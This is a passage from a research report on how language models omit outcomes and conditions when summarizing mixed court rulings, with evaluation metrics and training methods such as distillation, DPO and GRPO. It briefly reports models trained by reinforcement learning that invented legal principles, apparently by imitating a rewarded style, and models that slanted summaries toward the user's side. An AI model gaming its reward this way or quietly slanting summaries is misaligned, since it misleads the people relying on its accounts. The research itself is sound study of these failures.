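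The warrant rule catches a condition dropped from a summary of *Bartz*. A lenient fact checker might mark "Scanning purchased books is fair use" as supported, since Alsup did rule for Anthropic on scanning. Under the warrant rule, the support is only partial, because his reasoning depended on Anthropic destroying the paper copies and not distributing the scans. The sentence omits those limits, so it fails. It would pass if it read "Alsup ruled that Anthropic's scanning was fair use because it destroyed the paper copies and did not distribute the scans." Naming the judge also shows that this is one trial court's decision and not settled law.

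Checking the authority for each claim does not catch an outcome that the summary omits. Taranukhin and Shwartz measure omissions separately with claim recall, the share of consequential claims in an answer key that the output includes. A claim is consequential if changing whether it is true could plausibly change what the user does, for example about a deadline or a legal risk. This test is a practical way to decide which conditions a summary must keep.

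Warrant can be too strict a test for summaries. A summary could report an overruled decision such as *Casey* faithfully and still fail if it presented the old rule as current law, which is a different fault from misreporting the decision. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that summaries may need lighter records than advice about deadlines.

Their evidence is also limited so far. They tested the labels on 18 answers to six questions, all of which they wrote themselves. Every answer passed the checks for real and relevant sources, but five of the six that simply stated a default rule failed on warrant. This shows that the labels can separate warrant from citation checks, but not how often real systems fail. They also say their case would be weaker if warrant scores rarely changed how systems rank.

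### A measure for flattening

No established benchmark measures flattening in summaries of rulings. The measure described here was devised for this report, and nobody has validated it against expert ratings. It combines ARC's separate labels for omissions and contradictions, *ChJGBench*'s focus on each order's conditions, and the test of which claims are consequential from the work on legal warrant.

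Before seeing any summaries, a lawyer writes an outcome table for each mixed ruling and marks the outcomes and conditions that the intended reader needs. Graders then calculate four figures:

- Outcome recall is the share of the marked outcomes that the summary reports correctly.
- Condition recall is the share of the marked conditions that the summary attaches to the right outcome.
- Contradiction rate is the share of the summary's claims that the ruling shows to be false.
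- Flattening rate is the share of mixed rulings that summaries report as having only one outcome.

For *Bartz*, the lawyer could mark four outcomes: fair use for training, fair use for scanning, no summary judgment on the pirated library, and no decision on other copies made from the library. The four conditions could be that the authors alleged no infringing output, that Anthropic destroyed the paper copies, that it did not distribute the scans, and that buying a pirated book later does not remove liability. The three test summaries then score as follows:

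| Measure | Reference | Partial | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (true claims) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Outcome recall | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Condition recall | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Contradiction rate | 0 of 3 (0%) | 0 of 2 (0%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Reports only one outcome? | No | Yes | Yes |
| ROUGE-1 F1 score, for comparison | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

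On a precision-only metric, the partial summary gets a perfect score, the same as the reference. On outcome recall, it scores lower than the reference but the same as the false summary, so the contradiction rate is needed to distinguish those two. Combining the figures into a single score would make it harder to see whether a system tends to leave things out or get them wrong.

All three summaries score zero on conditions, so 100% may be unrealistic for a short text. Alsup's own one-paragraph summary, in the order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, would not get full marks either. It gives three of the four outcomes and two of the four conditions, which are that Anthropic replaced its print copies with digital ones and did not redistribute them. It leaves out the undecided copies, the absence of infringing outputs and the effect of later purchases.

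The scores also depend on the lawyer's choices. If the lawyer decided that the undecided copies did not matter, the reference's outcome recall would rise to 100% and the partial summary's to 67%. Publishing the answer key with the scores would let readers judge those choices.

A summary either flattens a mixed ruling or doesn't, and the flattening rate is the share of mixed rulings that a system flattens. Including one-sided rulings would make the rate misleadingly low. Mixed outcomes made up 9% of the hand-coded cases in Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec's appeals data, so a system that flattened a third of them would flatten only 3% of all rulings. Testers should still check summaries of some one-sided rulings separately, because a system could avoid flattening by describing every ruling as mixed.

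The flattening rate can also make summaries look more faithful than they are. A summary that says only that the court granted a motion "in part" does not flatten the ruling, but its outcome recall may be zero. Rulings with one clear winner would not count toward the flattening rate, but testers would still need to calculate condition recall for them when they depend heavily on conditions, as the ruling on the training claim in *Kadrey* did.

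The main drawback is the time lawyers would have to spend. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that 250 questions with full warrant records would take 125 to 250 expert hours, and outcome tables for long rulings could take longer. Models might draft the tables, but Dou and colleagues found that filling in a checklist was much harder from court documents than from a finished summary. The best method for documents scored 46.9, compared with 72.2 for the best model working from summaries. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But if a draft table omits an outcome, any summary that omits the same outcome would still get full marks.

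## Which parts of a ruling summaries keep and which they drop

When a language model summarizes a ruling badly, it has usually left something out. In the largest test of what legal summaries cover, models omitted important facts about eight to eleven times as often as they misstated them. They covered the court's conclusions best, which helps explain how a summary can reduce a long judgment to its verdict. The person requesting the summary can also push the model toward this, as can a demand for plain language. None of the experiments on these points separated mixed rulings from the rest, so it is partly inference to say from them how summaries oversimplify mixed rulings.

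### A few important sentences in a long text

The test applied the ARC score to the 1,049 annotated Canadian cases. The labeled issues, reasons and conclusions make up roughly 340 of the 4,400 words in an average ruling and 180 of the 270 words in an average reference summary. A summarizer that picked sentences from a ruling at random would nearly always pick unlabeled ones.

Elaraby and Litman gave the rulings to eight models from 2024, all small enough to run on modest hardware. They prompted each model to summarize each ruling in as many words as its reference summary had, with no hint about what mattered. A small DeepSeek R1 model then checked every important fact against each summary.

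| Summaries | ARC score | Facts missing | Facts misstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 0.98 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.73 | 27.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.72 | 28.7% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.71 | 29.5% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 33.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 36.5% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 8B | 0.61 | 40.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.55 | 45.1% | 5.7% |
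| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.54 | 46.9% | 4.9% |

The smallest models did worst, but among the Qwen models, scores stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters. When GPT-4o judged the summaries of 100 of the cases, the best score fell to 0.68 and omissions outnumbered misstatements by at least twelve to one. The exact ratio therefore depends on the judge, but omissions were more common regardless.

Two features of the scoring affect that ratio. ARC checks only facts on the list of important ones, so it doesn't count invented details about anything else, and the summaries may contain more false statements than the table suggests. The distinction between missing and misstated facts is also unclear for qualifiers. In two examples from a parallel test on scientific articles, the summary omitted a comparison with an earlier method. GPT-4o marked one of these facts as misstated, because the omission made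 the summary misleading, and the other as missing. A condition dropped from a holding could likewise be counted as either missing or misstated.

Padding explains only some of the omissions. Elaraby and Litman also measured what share of the facts in each summary were important, using 100 summaries per model. The share was only 50% for Qwen2.5 3B and 88% for Qwen2.5 14B, yet the 14B model still missed more than a third of the important facts.

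The human score of 0.98 is not a fair target, because the list of important arguments comes from the reference summary, which can hardly fail to cover it. A second expert who summarized the same ruling might choose different points and score much lower. For the scientific articles, the list came from separate ratings of how relevant each sentence was. There the human summaries scored between 0.81 and 0.84, and the best model scored about 0.80. Elaraby and Litman attribute the wider gap in law to arguments being spread thinly through a ruling. That is probably part of the reason, since sentences with arguments make up 74% of the scientific articles, but the difference in how the lists were made must also explain some of the gap.

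Other evidence indicates that a gap remains. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five leading models on texts from five datasets and found the human ones more informative and faithful. On the Canadian cases, *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (Elaraby, Elhady and Litman, 2026) reports scores of 0.74 for both GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B without further training, barely above the best 2024 model. Qwen3-8B, also without further training, left out about 30% of the important facts and misstated 12%, so omissions were still more common than misstatements, but by a much smaller margin. These three models are all small, so 0.74 doesn't establish a limit for the strongest systems of late 2026.

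### Conclusions before reasons

In the 100 cases that GPT-4o judged, the models consistently covered conclusions better than issues or reasons. Elaraby and Litman tested whether the length or position of the passages explained this. Because long passages are harder to cover in full, they compared passages of similar length and found that length explained part of the difference. They also looked separately at rulings with at least 80% of their arguments in the first or last fifth of the text. The models still covered conclusions better in both checks.

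Elaraby and Litman also examined which parts of a ruling each summary drew on by finding the source sentences that best matched its wording. The models drew mostly on the beginning and the end, while the reference summaries followed no fixed pattern. Issues tend to come near the start of a ruling and conclusions near the end, so much of the court's reasoning is probably in the middle, which the models used less.

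Coverage also fell slightly when the important passages came later on average. Across all 1,049 cases, the correlation between average position and ARC score ranged from −0.14 to −0.21, depending on the model. Squaring these figures suggests that position accounts for 2% to 5% of the variation in scores. This result is consistent with the good coverage of conclusions, which come late, because the calculation averages the positions of all the important passages in a ruling. A case counts as "late" when most of its important reasoning is deep in the text, wherever the final order is.

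A summarizer with these habits would tend to report a court's result without the conditions attached to it. A court usually states its result in the conclusion and explains in its reasons what the result depended on. Judge Alsup's formal conclusion in *Bartz* doesn't mention that the paper books were destroyed or that the plaintiffs made no claim about Claude's output. A model that covered the ending well and the middle badly could write only that "scanning the purchased books was fair use." In *Kadrey*, it could report that Meta won and leave out the weak evidence that decided the case.

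This step is an inference, because Elaraby and Litman did not score conditions or separate mixed rulings from others. The same tendencies could help preserve some split outcomes. A model that favors conclusions should pick up a statement on the last page of an opinion that the court affirms in part and reverses in part. The risk is greater for rulings that decide claims one at a time, where the result on an early claim may appear in the middle of the opinion, and for rulings with a simple outcome and an important limit.

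### The person who asks

Some summaries leave things out because the user wanted one side's view. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) used 200 German-language decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal cases and half private disputes. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each summarized every decision four times, for a total of 1,600 summaries. Each model wrote once with no role, once as a judge and once for each side (prosecutor and defense attorney in criminal cases, attorneys for the plaintiff and the respondent in private disputes).

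The prompts differed in more than the job title. With no role, the model only had to summarize the judgment. The prosecutor's prompt included the duty to consider evidence on both sides. With the defense attorney's prompt, the model had to give the legal arguments that supported the client, the facts behind them, and a rebuttal of likely counterarguments.

GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model then listed each decision's facts and reasoning and checked which of them each summary included. The summaries for attorneys contained fewer of the court's facts than those for a judge or for no role. o1's summaries for defense attorneys averaged 670 words, compared with 337 for its summaries with no role, so lack of space does not explain the difference. The extra words presumably went into argument. Coverage of the court's reasoning varied too much between models and cases to show a clear pattern.

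The evidence that the attorneys' summaries favored facts that helped their side is weaker. Cho and colleagues subtracted the share of unfavorable facts that a summary included from the share of favorable ones. Counting facts as favorable if they helped the defendant, the difference was 1 or 4 percentage points for the defense attorney's summaries, depending on the model judge, and 0 or 2 for the prosecutor's. But it was about 5 points for summaries with no role, higher than for the ones that were supposed to help the defendant. The results also varied by several points across combinations of models. In private disputes, the two model judges gave conflicting results on whether the plaintiff's attorney's summary leaned toward the plaintiff at all.

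The evidence of a slant is somewhat better for the court's reasoning. In the criminal cases, every kind of summary included more of the reasoning that hurt the defendant than of the reasoning that helped. The gap was about 10 points in summaries for prosecutors and 3 in summaries for defense attorneys.

Human readers saw a much stronger effect. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases and judged whether each one favored the defendant or, in private disputes, the plaintiff. All of o1's summaries for defense attorneys favored the defendant, compared with fewer than 20% of its summaries for prosecutors. This result rests on only five criminal cases. But because the differences in the facts were small, it suggests that much of the slant came from emphasis and argument, which a checklist of facts would not detect.

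The result is less surprising than the paper's title might suggest, because the prompts asked for the client's best arguments and a model should supply them. Cho and colleagues worry more about models that infer a user's role from earlier conversations and slant a summary without being asked, but they did not test this. They also recorded only which side won and did not report mixed outcomes separately.

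A summary of a mixed ruling can easily be one-sided without containing a false sentence, because each side won something. A lawyer for a technology company who asked for the helpful parts of *Bartz* would get the results on training and scanning, and a lawyer for authors would get the result on the pirated library. Both would know what they had asked for, but a client or colleague who was forwarded the summary might take it for a neutral account.

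### Plain language

A summary may also leave out conditions to make a ruling simpler, and most people could not follow a ruling without some simplification. Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024), in *Translating Legalese*, tested whether GPT-4 could explain 15 prominent US Supreme Court decisions to the public. The cases covered affirmative action, abortion, police searches, labor and LGBT rights.

GPT-4 wrote each summary in stages. It first condensed the facts, then the official syllabus, which, unlike most full opinions, was short enough to fit into the model. It then rewrote the result as at most ten short paragraphs at a seventh-grade reading level. A condition left out of the syllabus or the intermediate summary was unlikely to appear in the final version. GPT-4 was also prompted to persuade the reader that the majority was right, because earlier versions had added counterarguments and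 commentary. It was also prompted not to identify the opinion's author, which would make a ruling like *Bakke* very hard to explain.

In July 2023, 120 people each read summaries of five cases from different areas of law. For each case, they randomly received either GPT-4's summary or a short professional one from the legal website Justia. They then had to name the area of law and say which way the decision went, for example whether the judges favored or opposed affirmative action.

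Nearly all readers identified the area of law correctly. Readers of GPT-4's summaries identified the direction of the decision correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 74% for all readers, which implies around 70% for readers of the Justia summaries. A guess would be right half the time, so a score of 80% would result if 60% of readers knew the answer and the rest guessed. Readers also found GPT-4's summaries clearer and were more willing to share them, especially if they had not been to college.

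This is good evidence that plain language helps people learn which side won. Ash and colleagues did not ask about the conditions attached to a ruling, so their results don't show whether readers understood them. A reader who reduced the ruling to a win or a loss could still get full marks. For a mixed ruling like *Bakke*, neither "favored" nor "opposed" would be correct.

A legal professional read all the summaries and was satisfied that they were faithful to the Court's arguments. The texts do contain many of the limits, but several of them state a limit in the middle and then drop it from the ending:

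- The summary of *Riley v. California* explains that police may search an arrested person's phone without a warrant in an emergency. Its last paragraph says only that they need a warrant.
- The summary of the 2023 ruling against Harvard's admissions system notes that schools may still consider how race has affected an applicant's life. The two closing paragraphs leave this out.
- In *Glacier Northwest v. Teamsters*, a company sued a union over concrete that was lost in a strike. The summary says at one point "if these allegations are true", but its conclusion calls the company's claims "valid". The Court had only decided that the lawsuit could go forward on the facts that the company alleged.

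The first two endings omit part of the ruling, and the third contradicts it. In each case, a reader who remembered only the last paragraph would think the ruling was simpler than it is.

Simple wording can also hide who decided what. According to the summary of *United States v. Jones*, a case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, "the court" let the police use data from public roads. The summary doesn't identify this as the trial court, whose view did not prevail, so many readers would assume it was the Supreme Court.

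A later experiment suggests that readers may misjudge how well they understand a ruling. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a reading tool that explains Chinese judgments and links each explanation to its source passage. Sixteen people without legal training used the tool and an ordinary PDF on separate occasions. They were faster with the tool, found the work easier and thought they understood the decision better, but their comprehension scores did not reliably differ. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. It also compared the tool with the full judgment, whereas the experiment by Ash and colleagues used an expert's summary for comparison.

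Chen and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had been through legal proceedings. About 71% struggled with the parts of their judgment on whether evidence was admissible, 68% with references to statutes and 65% with the judge's reasoning. A writer who wants to make a judgment easy to read will be tempted to cut these parts, but they are where a court is most likely to explain what its decision depends on.

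### Lost qualifiers in science and medicine

The closest direct test of whether models drop qualifiers comes from outside law. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broader than the original if it turned a finding about particular participants into a general claim, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. One original reported that two specific weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

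DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. On full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries experts wrote for doctors. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of overgeneralizing compared with a simple request. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

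The same change in a legal summary would turn a ruling on Anthropic's scanning into the general claim that "scanning books is fair use". But some of the changes Peters and Chin-Yee counted are harmless, and the models they tested are old, so their percentages do not apply to summaries of rulings.

Newer models show a related fault when summarizing medical records. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b preserve a doctor's uncertainty about a diagnosis. With an ordinary prompt, their summaries kept only 50% to 55% of the clinical findings the study tracked. When the models distorted the uncertainty, they almost always turned a hedged statement into a definite one.

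Models may overgeneralize in summaries because they rate sweeping claims too highly. *Generics in science communication* found that language models rated general scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or experts did. If a model treats "the drug works" as nearly equivalent to "the drug worked in this trial", it may leave out the qualification. Nobody has shown that this causes the overgeneralized summaries, and models may not rate judges' conclusions as highly as scientists'.

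## Prompting and training models to keep outcomes and conditions

Developers can change what a summary keeps by rewriting the prompt or training the model further. Researchers have tried both on court rulings, mostly with models small enough to run on modest hardware. Their experiments show how to get more of a ruling's important content into a summary. The same methods may also preserve a second outcome or a condition, but this is an inference, because none of the researchers reported separate results for mixed rulings.

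### Listing outcomes before writing

A model that first lists every question the court decided can write its summary from that list, and a reader can check the list against the ruling. How much this helps depends on what the list can record. *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (Vishnuprabha, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini Pro to fill in a template for Indian judgments so that lawyers could search them for precedents. The template has fields for the facts, issues, reasoning, final judgment, statutes and precedents, and another labelled "Case disposed of in favour of". That field allows only one winner, so it encourages a model to reduce a split ruling to a win for one side. For *Bartz*, a model would have to pick Anthropic or the plaintiffs, or improvise, although it could still describe the split under "Final Judgment".

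Legal scholars and students checked the results for 50 judgments field by field. Precision was close to 90% for most fields, but recall was notably low for facts, statutes and precedents. Vishnuprabha and colleagues say statutes were missing because the model extracted only the relevant ones. That may be right, but a model that filters for relevance can also drop a condition from a summary.

They also tried five longer judgments, of about 10,000 to 108,000 words. Their system cut each into overlapping chunks and gave the model the four that best matched the prompt. When a single prompt covered the whole template, experts rated the results 5 and 4 out of 5 for the two shortest judgments and 2 for the other three. Experts rated all five results 5 when the prompts were simpler or led the model through the task step by step. Current models can read far more text at once than Gemini Pro could,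 but any system that retrieves pieces of a ruling can still miss a claim decided in a piece it did not retrieve. *Nyay-Darpan* also splits the work, with separate prompts for six parts of a consumer case, including the issues and the relief.

A design from Italy comes closer to an outcome table. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used DeepSeek V3 to process about 330,000 tax court judgments at roughly a third of a cent each. The model must find the main legal issues in a judgment and phrase each as a question beginning with "Whether". For each issue, it gives the outcome, the side it favored, the relevant facts, the law and the judge's reasoning. If a taxpayer wins on whether the appeal is admissible but loses on the tax itself, the output lists the two outcomes separately.

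The prompt's instruction to expect "typically one or two" issues could lead the model to stop early when a court decided five. The prompt also has no field for conditions, so a limit on the outcome might end up among the facts or in the reasoning, or be left out.

Listing first can also carry an early mistake into the summary. Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2026), in *A Tree-of-Thoughts Inspired Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Judgement Summarization using LLMs*, tested a sequence of three prompts on 50 Indian judgments. The model copied the key sentences on the facts, issues, holding and reasoning, rated its selection for completeness, and then wrote a summary from those sentences alone. The summary therefore could not include an outcome that the model missed in the first step. The second prompt, as printed, supplies the selected sentences but not the judgment, which makes it hard for the model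 to notice omissions.

The gains were small. With DeepSeek-R1, the ROUGE-2 score was 0.306, compared with 0.295 for a prompt that only selected sentences and 0.249 for one that only paraphrased. With Llama 3.2, the three scores were 0.239, 0.224 and 0.230. Deroy and colleagues used only metrics that compare a summary with a reference, so their results can't show whether the extra steps preserved more outcomes.

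A prompt for mixed rulings could require the model to fill in an outcome table before writing any prose, with a row for every claim, party, act and remedy. Each row would give the result, its conditions, the procedural stage and a supporting quotation. Dou and colleagues do something similar for whole lawsuits by putting their checklist in the summarization prompt. None of these teams tested a full outcome table.

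### Planning compared with training

Elaraby and colleagues made the most useful comparison of prompting and training. They took four versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and scored their summaries of the 1,049 annotated Canadian rulings with the ARC score, which measures coverage of a ruling's important arguments. Each version wrote summaries under four conditions:

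- With a plain prompt, the model only had to summarize the ruling in a set number of words.
- With a planning prompt, it first listed every argument as an issue, the court's reasoning and a conclusion, with one line for each part and the most decisive argument first. It then wrote a summary covering all of them.
- After expert tuning, it had trained on 1,000 other Canadian rulings with summaries that legal experts had written.
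- After distillation, it had trained on the same 1,000 rulings with summaries by a larger model, the "teacher". One teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the other was Qwen3-14B.

Expert tuning and distillation use the same loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the target summary has T tokens, g₁ to g_T, the loss is:

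Loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(gₜ | g₁ … gₜ₋₁, prompt, ruling)

P is the probability the model assigns to the target's next token, given the prompt, the ruling and the target's earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

This loss gives every token the same weight. The phrase "in part" is only two words of a 250-word target, so a model that learned everything except that phrase would have nearly as low a loss as a perfect one.

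The table gives the average ARC scores with Qwen3's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, turned off.

| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.408 | 0.522 | 0.631 | 0.658 |
| Planning prompt | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.679 | 0.698 |
| Training on expert summaries | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.571 | 0.526 |
| Training on GPT-5-mini's summaries | 0.553 | 0.652 | 0.712 | 0.741 |
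| Training on Qwen3-14B's summaries | 0.621 | 0.717 | 0.744 | 0.781 |

Planning helped at every size, and the smallest model gained most. Thinking mode with a plain prompt helped less, raising the smallest model's score to 0.514 and changing the others by less than 0.01. The legal structure of the plan apparently helped, not just the extra text before the answer. But the one-line limit leaves little room for conditions, and ranking arguments by how decisive they are could push a second outcome to the bottom.

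Distillation from Qwen3-14B did better than planning at every size. In the 8B model, it cut missing important facts from 30.0% to 17.4% and misstated ones from 11.9% to 9.1%. The trained 8B model also beat its teacher's score of 0.738. ARC does not penalize extra words, so anyone building on that result should check that the student's summaries were not simply longer.

Training the student on the teacher's reasoning as well as its summaries raised coverage by at most about 0.01, so the summaries alone apparently contain most of what the student needs to learn for coverage.

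### Why expert summaries did worse

Expert tuning helped the two smallest models and hurt the two largest. This is surprising because the ARC score's list of important facts comes from the same kind of expert summaries. Elaraby and colleagues looked for an explanation in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that each next token is about as hard for the model to predict as a random choice among 10 options. Before any training, median perplexity ranged across the student models from 10 to 19 for Qwen3-14B's summaries, 14 to 29 for GPT-5-mini's, and 34 to 77 for the experts'. Some expert summaries had perplexities in the thousands.

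The experts' writing style was very unfamiliar to the student models, and 1,000 examples were probably too few to learn it. The models picked up fragments of the style but did not learn what experts include. One summary by the smallest model contained only a statement that the plaintiff had received a fixed sum in costs. The larger models stayed fluent but sometimes left out the decision and described the procedural background or one party's allegations instead. A well-formed 265-word summary by the 4B model got an ARC score of 0.

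Elaraby and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, which comes from a different company than the teacher, Qwen3-14B. Training on expert summaries lowered its score from 0.691 to 0.482, while training on Qwen3-14B's summaries raised it to 0.746, so a shared design does not explain the teacher's advantage. They present the link with perplexity as a correlation, not a full explanation. The result might be different with many more expert summaries, or with a method that changed more of the model's weights.

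This is a problem for mixed rulings because lawyers are most likely to get the outcomes right. A model could draft each summary, and a lawyer could then correct the outcomes and conditions with as few changes as possible. The target would then be accurate and still easy for the student model to learn.

### Ten examples and more false statements

Most of the benefit of distillation came from about ten training examples. In two runs with different examples, the 1.7B model's score rose from 0.522 to 0.683 and 0.652 after ten rulings. With 100 rulings it reached 0.734 and 0.749, and with 1,000 it fell slightly to 0.717. The 4B model followed the same pattern. A likely reason is that the student models could already interpret most of the text and only had to learn what belongs in the summary. Although ten examples can show that courts' reasons matter, they can't cover all the ways a court may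 qualify a result, so a model might need more examples to learn to keep conditions.

In the smallest model, distillation from Qwen3-14B reduced the share of missing facts from 55.9% to 31.3%, but the share of misstated facts rose from 10.2% to 12.2%. Elaraby and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size before training makes it more accurate. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation. The model mentioned many more facts after training, so it had more chances to misstate one. Of the facts it mentioned, it got 23% wrong before training and 18% afterward. When GPT-5-mini was the teacher, this share hardly changed. Training therefore didn't make the model less accurate about the facts it mentioned, but a reader would still find more false statements in each summary.

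The scores may also overstate how well summaries preserve qualifications. In *Ezurike v. Ezurike*, a Nova Scotia custody case, the court reasoned that the father's extra free time did not outweigh the other factors, which favored the mother. The model judge credited one summary with this point because it mentioned the father's access on alternate weekends, but that detail describes the custody arrangement, not how the court weighed his free time. A model judge that accepts such loose matches would miss many lost conditions.

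### Rulings cut short in training

Elaraby and colleagues cut every training ruling to its first 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) because earlier work had found that training on shorter texts carries over to longer ones. The test rulings average 4,382 words, and a ruling of that length would lose about its last third, where courts usually put their final orders. If the teacher model worked from the same shortened text, it could not include an order that came after the cut, and the student model would be trained on summaries without it.

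The cut may also have put expert tuning at an unfair disadvantage. The experts presumably summarized whole rulings, so their summaries would include outcomes missing from the student's input. Training on such pairs could teach a model to guess how a case ended. This mismatch might also explain some of the high perplexity.

Elaraby and colleagues repeated the distillation from Qwen3-14B with limits of about 8,000 and 16,000 tokens for the 1.7B and 4B models, and scores improved only slightly. This is reassuring about overall coverage, but the ARC score averages conclusions with issues and reasons, so it could obscure a change in how often summaries report the final order. A better check would score only the conclusions that appear after the cut and would include expert tuning.

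### Learning from pairs of summaries

Distillation gives a model good summaries to imitate but never shows it a bad one. Preference training uses two summaries of the same text, one better than the other, and teaches the model to favor the better one. The most common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. For a better summary y⁺ and a worse summary y⁻, the loss is:

Loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺) ÷ π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) ÷ π₀(y⁻))])

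Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a whole summary, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly each pair counts. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the better summary by 2 and lowers that of the worse one by 3, the bracket becomes 5, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.47.

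Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, used two automatic metrics to decide which summaries were better. For each source text, a model wrote two summaries with very similar wording, so that the pair would differ in facts more than in style. SummaC tested whether the source supported each summary, and SBERTScore measured how similar each summary's sentences were in meaning to those in the source. Ye and colleagues kept a pair only if both metrics scored the same summary higher, which removed between 27% and 37% of the pairs.

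The training used news articles and Reddit posts with one-sentence summaries, so the results are not direct evidence about legal summaries. On news, a separate measure of factual consistency rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, an older and much smaller model, but only from 86.1 to 88.7 for Llama 3.2. When the pairs were chosen using only one metric, Llama's score sometimes fell below its starting value.

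Requiring metrics to agree removes errors that only one of them makes, but it does not correct a weakness they share. Neither SummaC nor SBERTScore checks a summary against a list of points it must contain. A summary of *Bartz* that omits the pirated library also contains fewer claims that they might wrongly reject than a full summary does, so both could easily score it higher. Filtering on their agreement would then teach the model to leave out the library.

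The results show signs of this. When ChatGPT compared overall quality, it usually preferred the summaries that the models had written before this training. Ye and colleagues looked at its reasons and found that, to reduce the risk of errors, their trained models had dropped some details that the researchers call unnecessary. Those details may have been unnecessary in a one-sentence summary of a news story, but a similar detail in a ruling could be a condition.

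In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) designed their pairs of summaries to avoid this problem when summarizing hospital stays. A model wrote eight summaries from each set of patient records, and a second model checked every claim in them. A pair qualified only if the better summary had clearly more support and the number of claims in the two differed by no more than six. The scoring also rewarded additional claims, up to a limit.

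Training on 1,513 such pairs cut the share of contradicted claims from 11.6% to 6.4%, as judged by GPT-4o, and raised the average number of supported claims per summary from 12.0 to 14.6. When Liu and colleagues removed the controls on coverage and repetition, the preferred summaries in the training pairs made about 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones. As expected, models trained on these pairs wrote modestly fewer supported claims per summary, 12.4 compared with 13.1 for matched models trained with the controls. They also repeated themselves more.

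For a mixed ruling, the pairs would have to match, or deliberately differ, in the outcomes and conditions they contain, not just match in the number of claims. A summary could name the judge instead of mentioning the trial over pirated copies and still have the same number of claims.

### Rewards from a rubric

Preference training usually uses a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new texts throughout training, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The result therefore depends heavily on how the texts are scored. *ReGal* (Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to summaries of Indian Supreme Court judgments, with a reward based mainly on shared wording and similarity to a reference. The summaries got worse even by that standard. ROUGE-1 was 0.47 for the original Llama 2 model, 0.44 after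 training on reference summaries and 0.41 after reinforcement learning.

Nigam and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning led their models to invent legal principles and precedents, and they suspect the models learned to imitate the style that earned rewards. They used Llama 2, an old model, and trained it only briefly, so the result is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general, but better evidence that rewarding similarity to a reference teaches fidelity poorly.

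A rubric is a more specific standard, with a separate mark for each quality. Su, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization*, used one to train Judge-R1, a system that drafts Chinese criminal judgments from the facts of a case. Legal correctness, which covers the charges, statutes, prison terms and fines, counts for 60% of the reward. A draft that acquits someone the court convicted gets no credit for legal correctness. Similarity to the real judgment counts for 30%, and the length and variety of the model's reasoning count for 10%.

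Judge-R1 learns through group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes 16 drafts for each case, and a program compares each draft's reward with the others:

Advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (group standard deviation + ε)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Training makes drafts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 drafts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that case. A model that never mentions a second outcome therefore has no better draft from which to learn to include it.

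The table compares Judge-R1 with the same models after ordinary training on example judgments. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary training | Qwen2.5-3B, Judge-R1 | Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | Qwen3-4B, Judge-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, F1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
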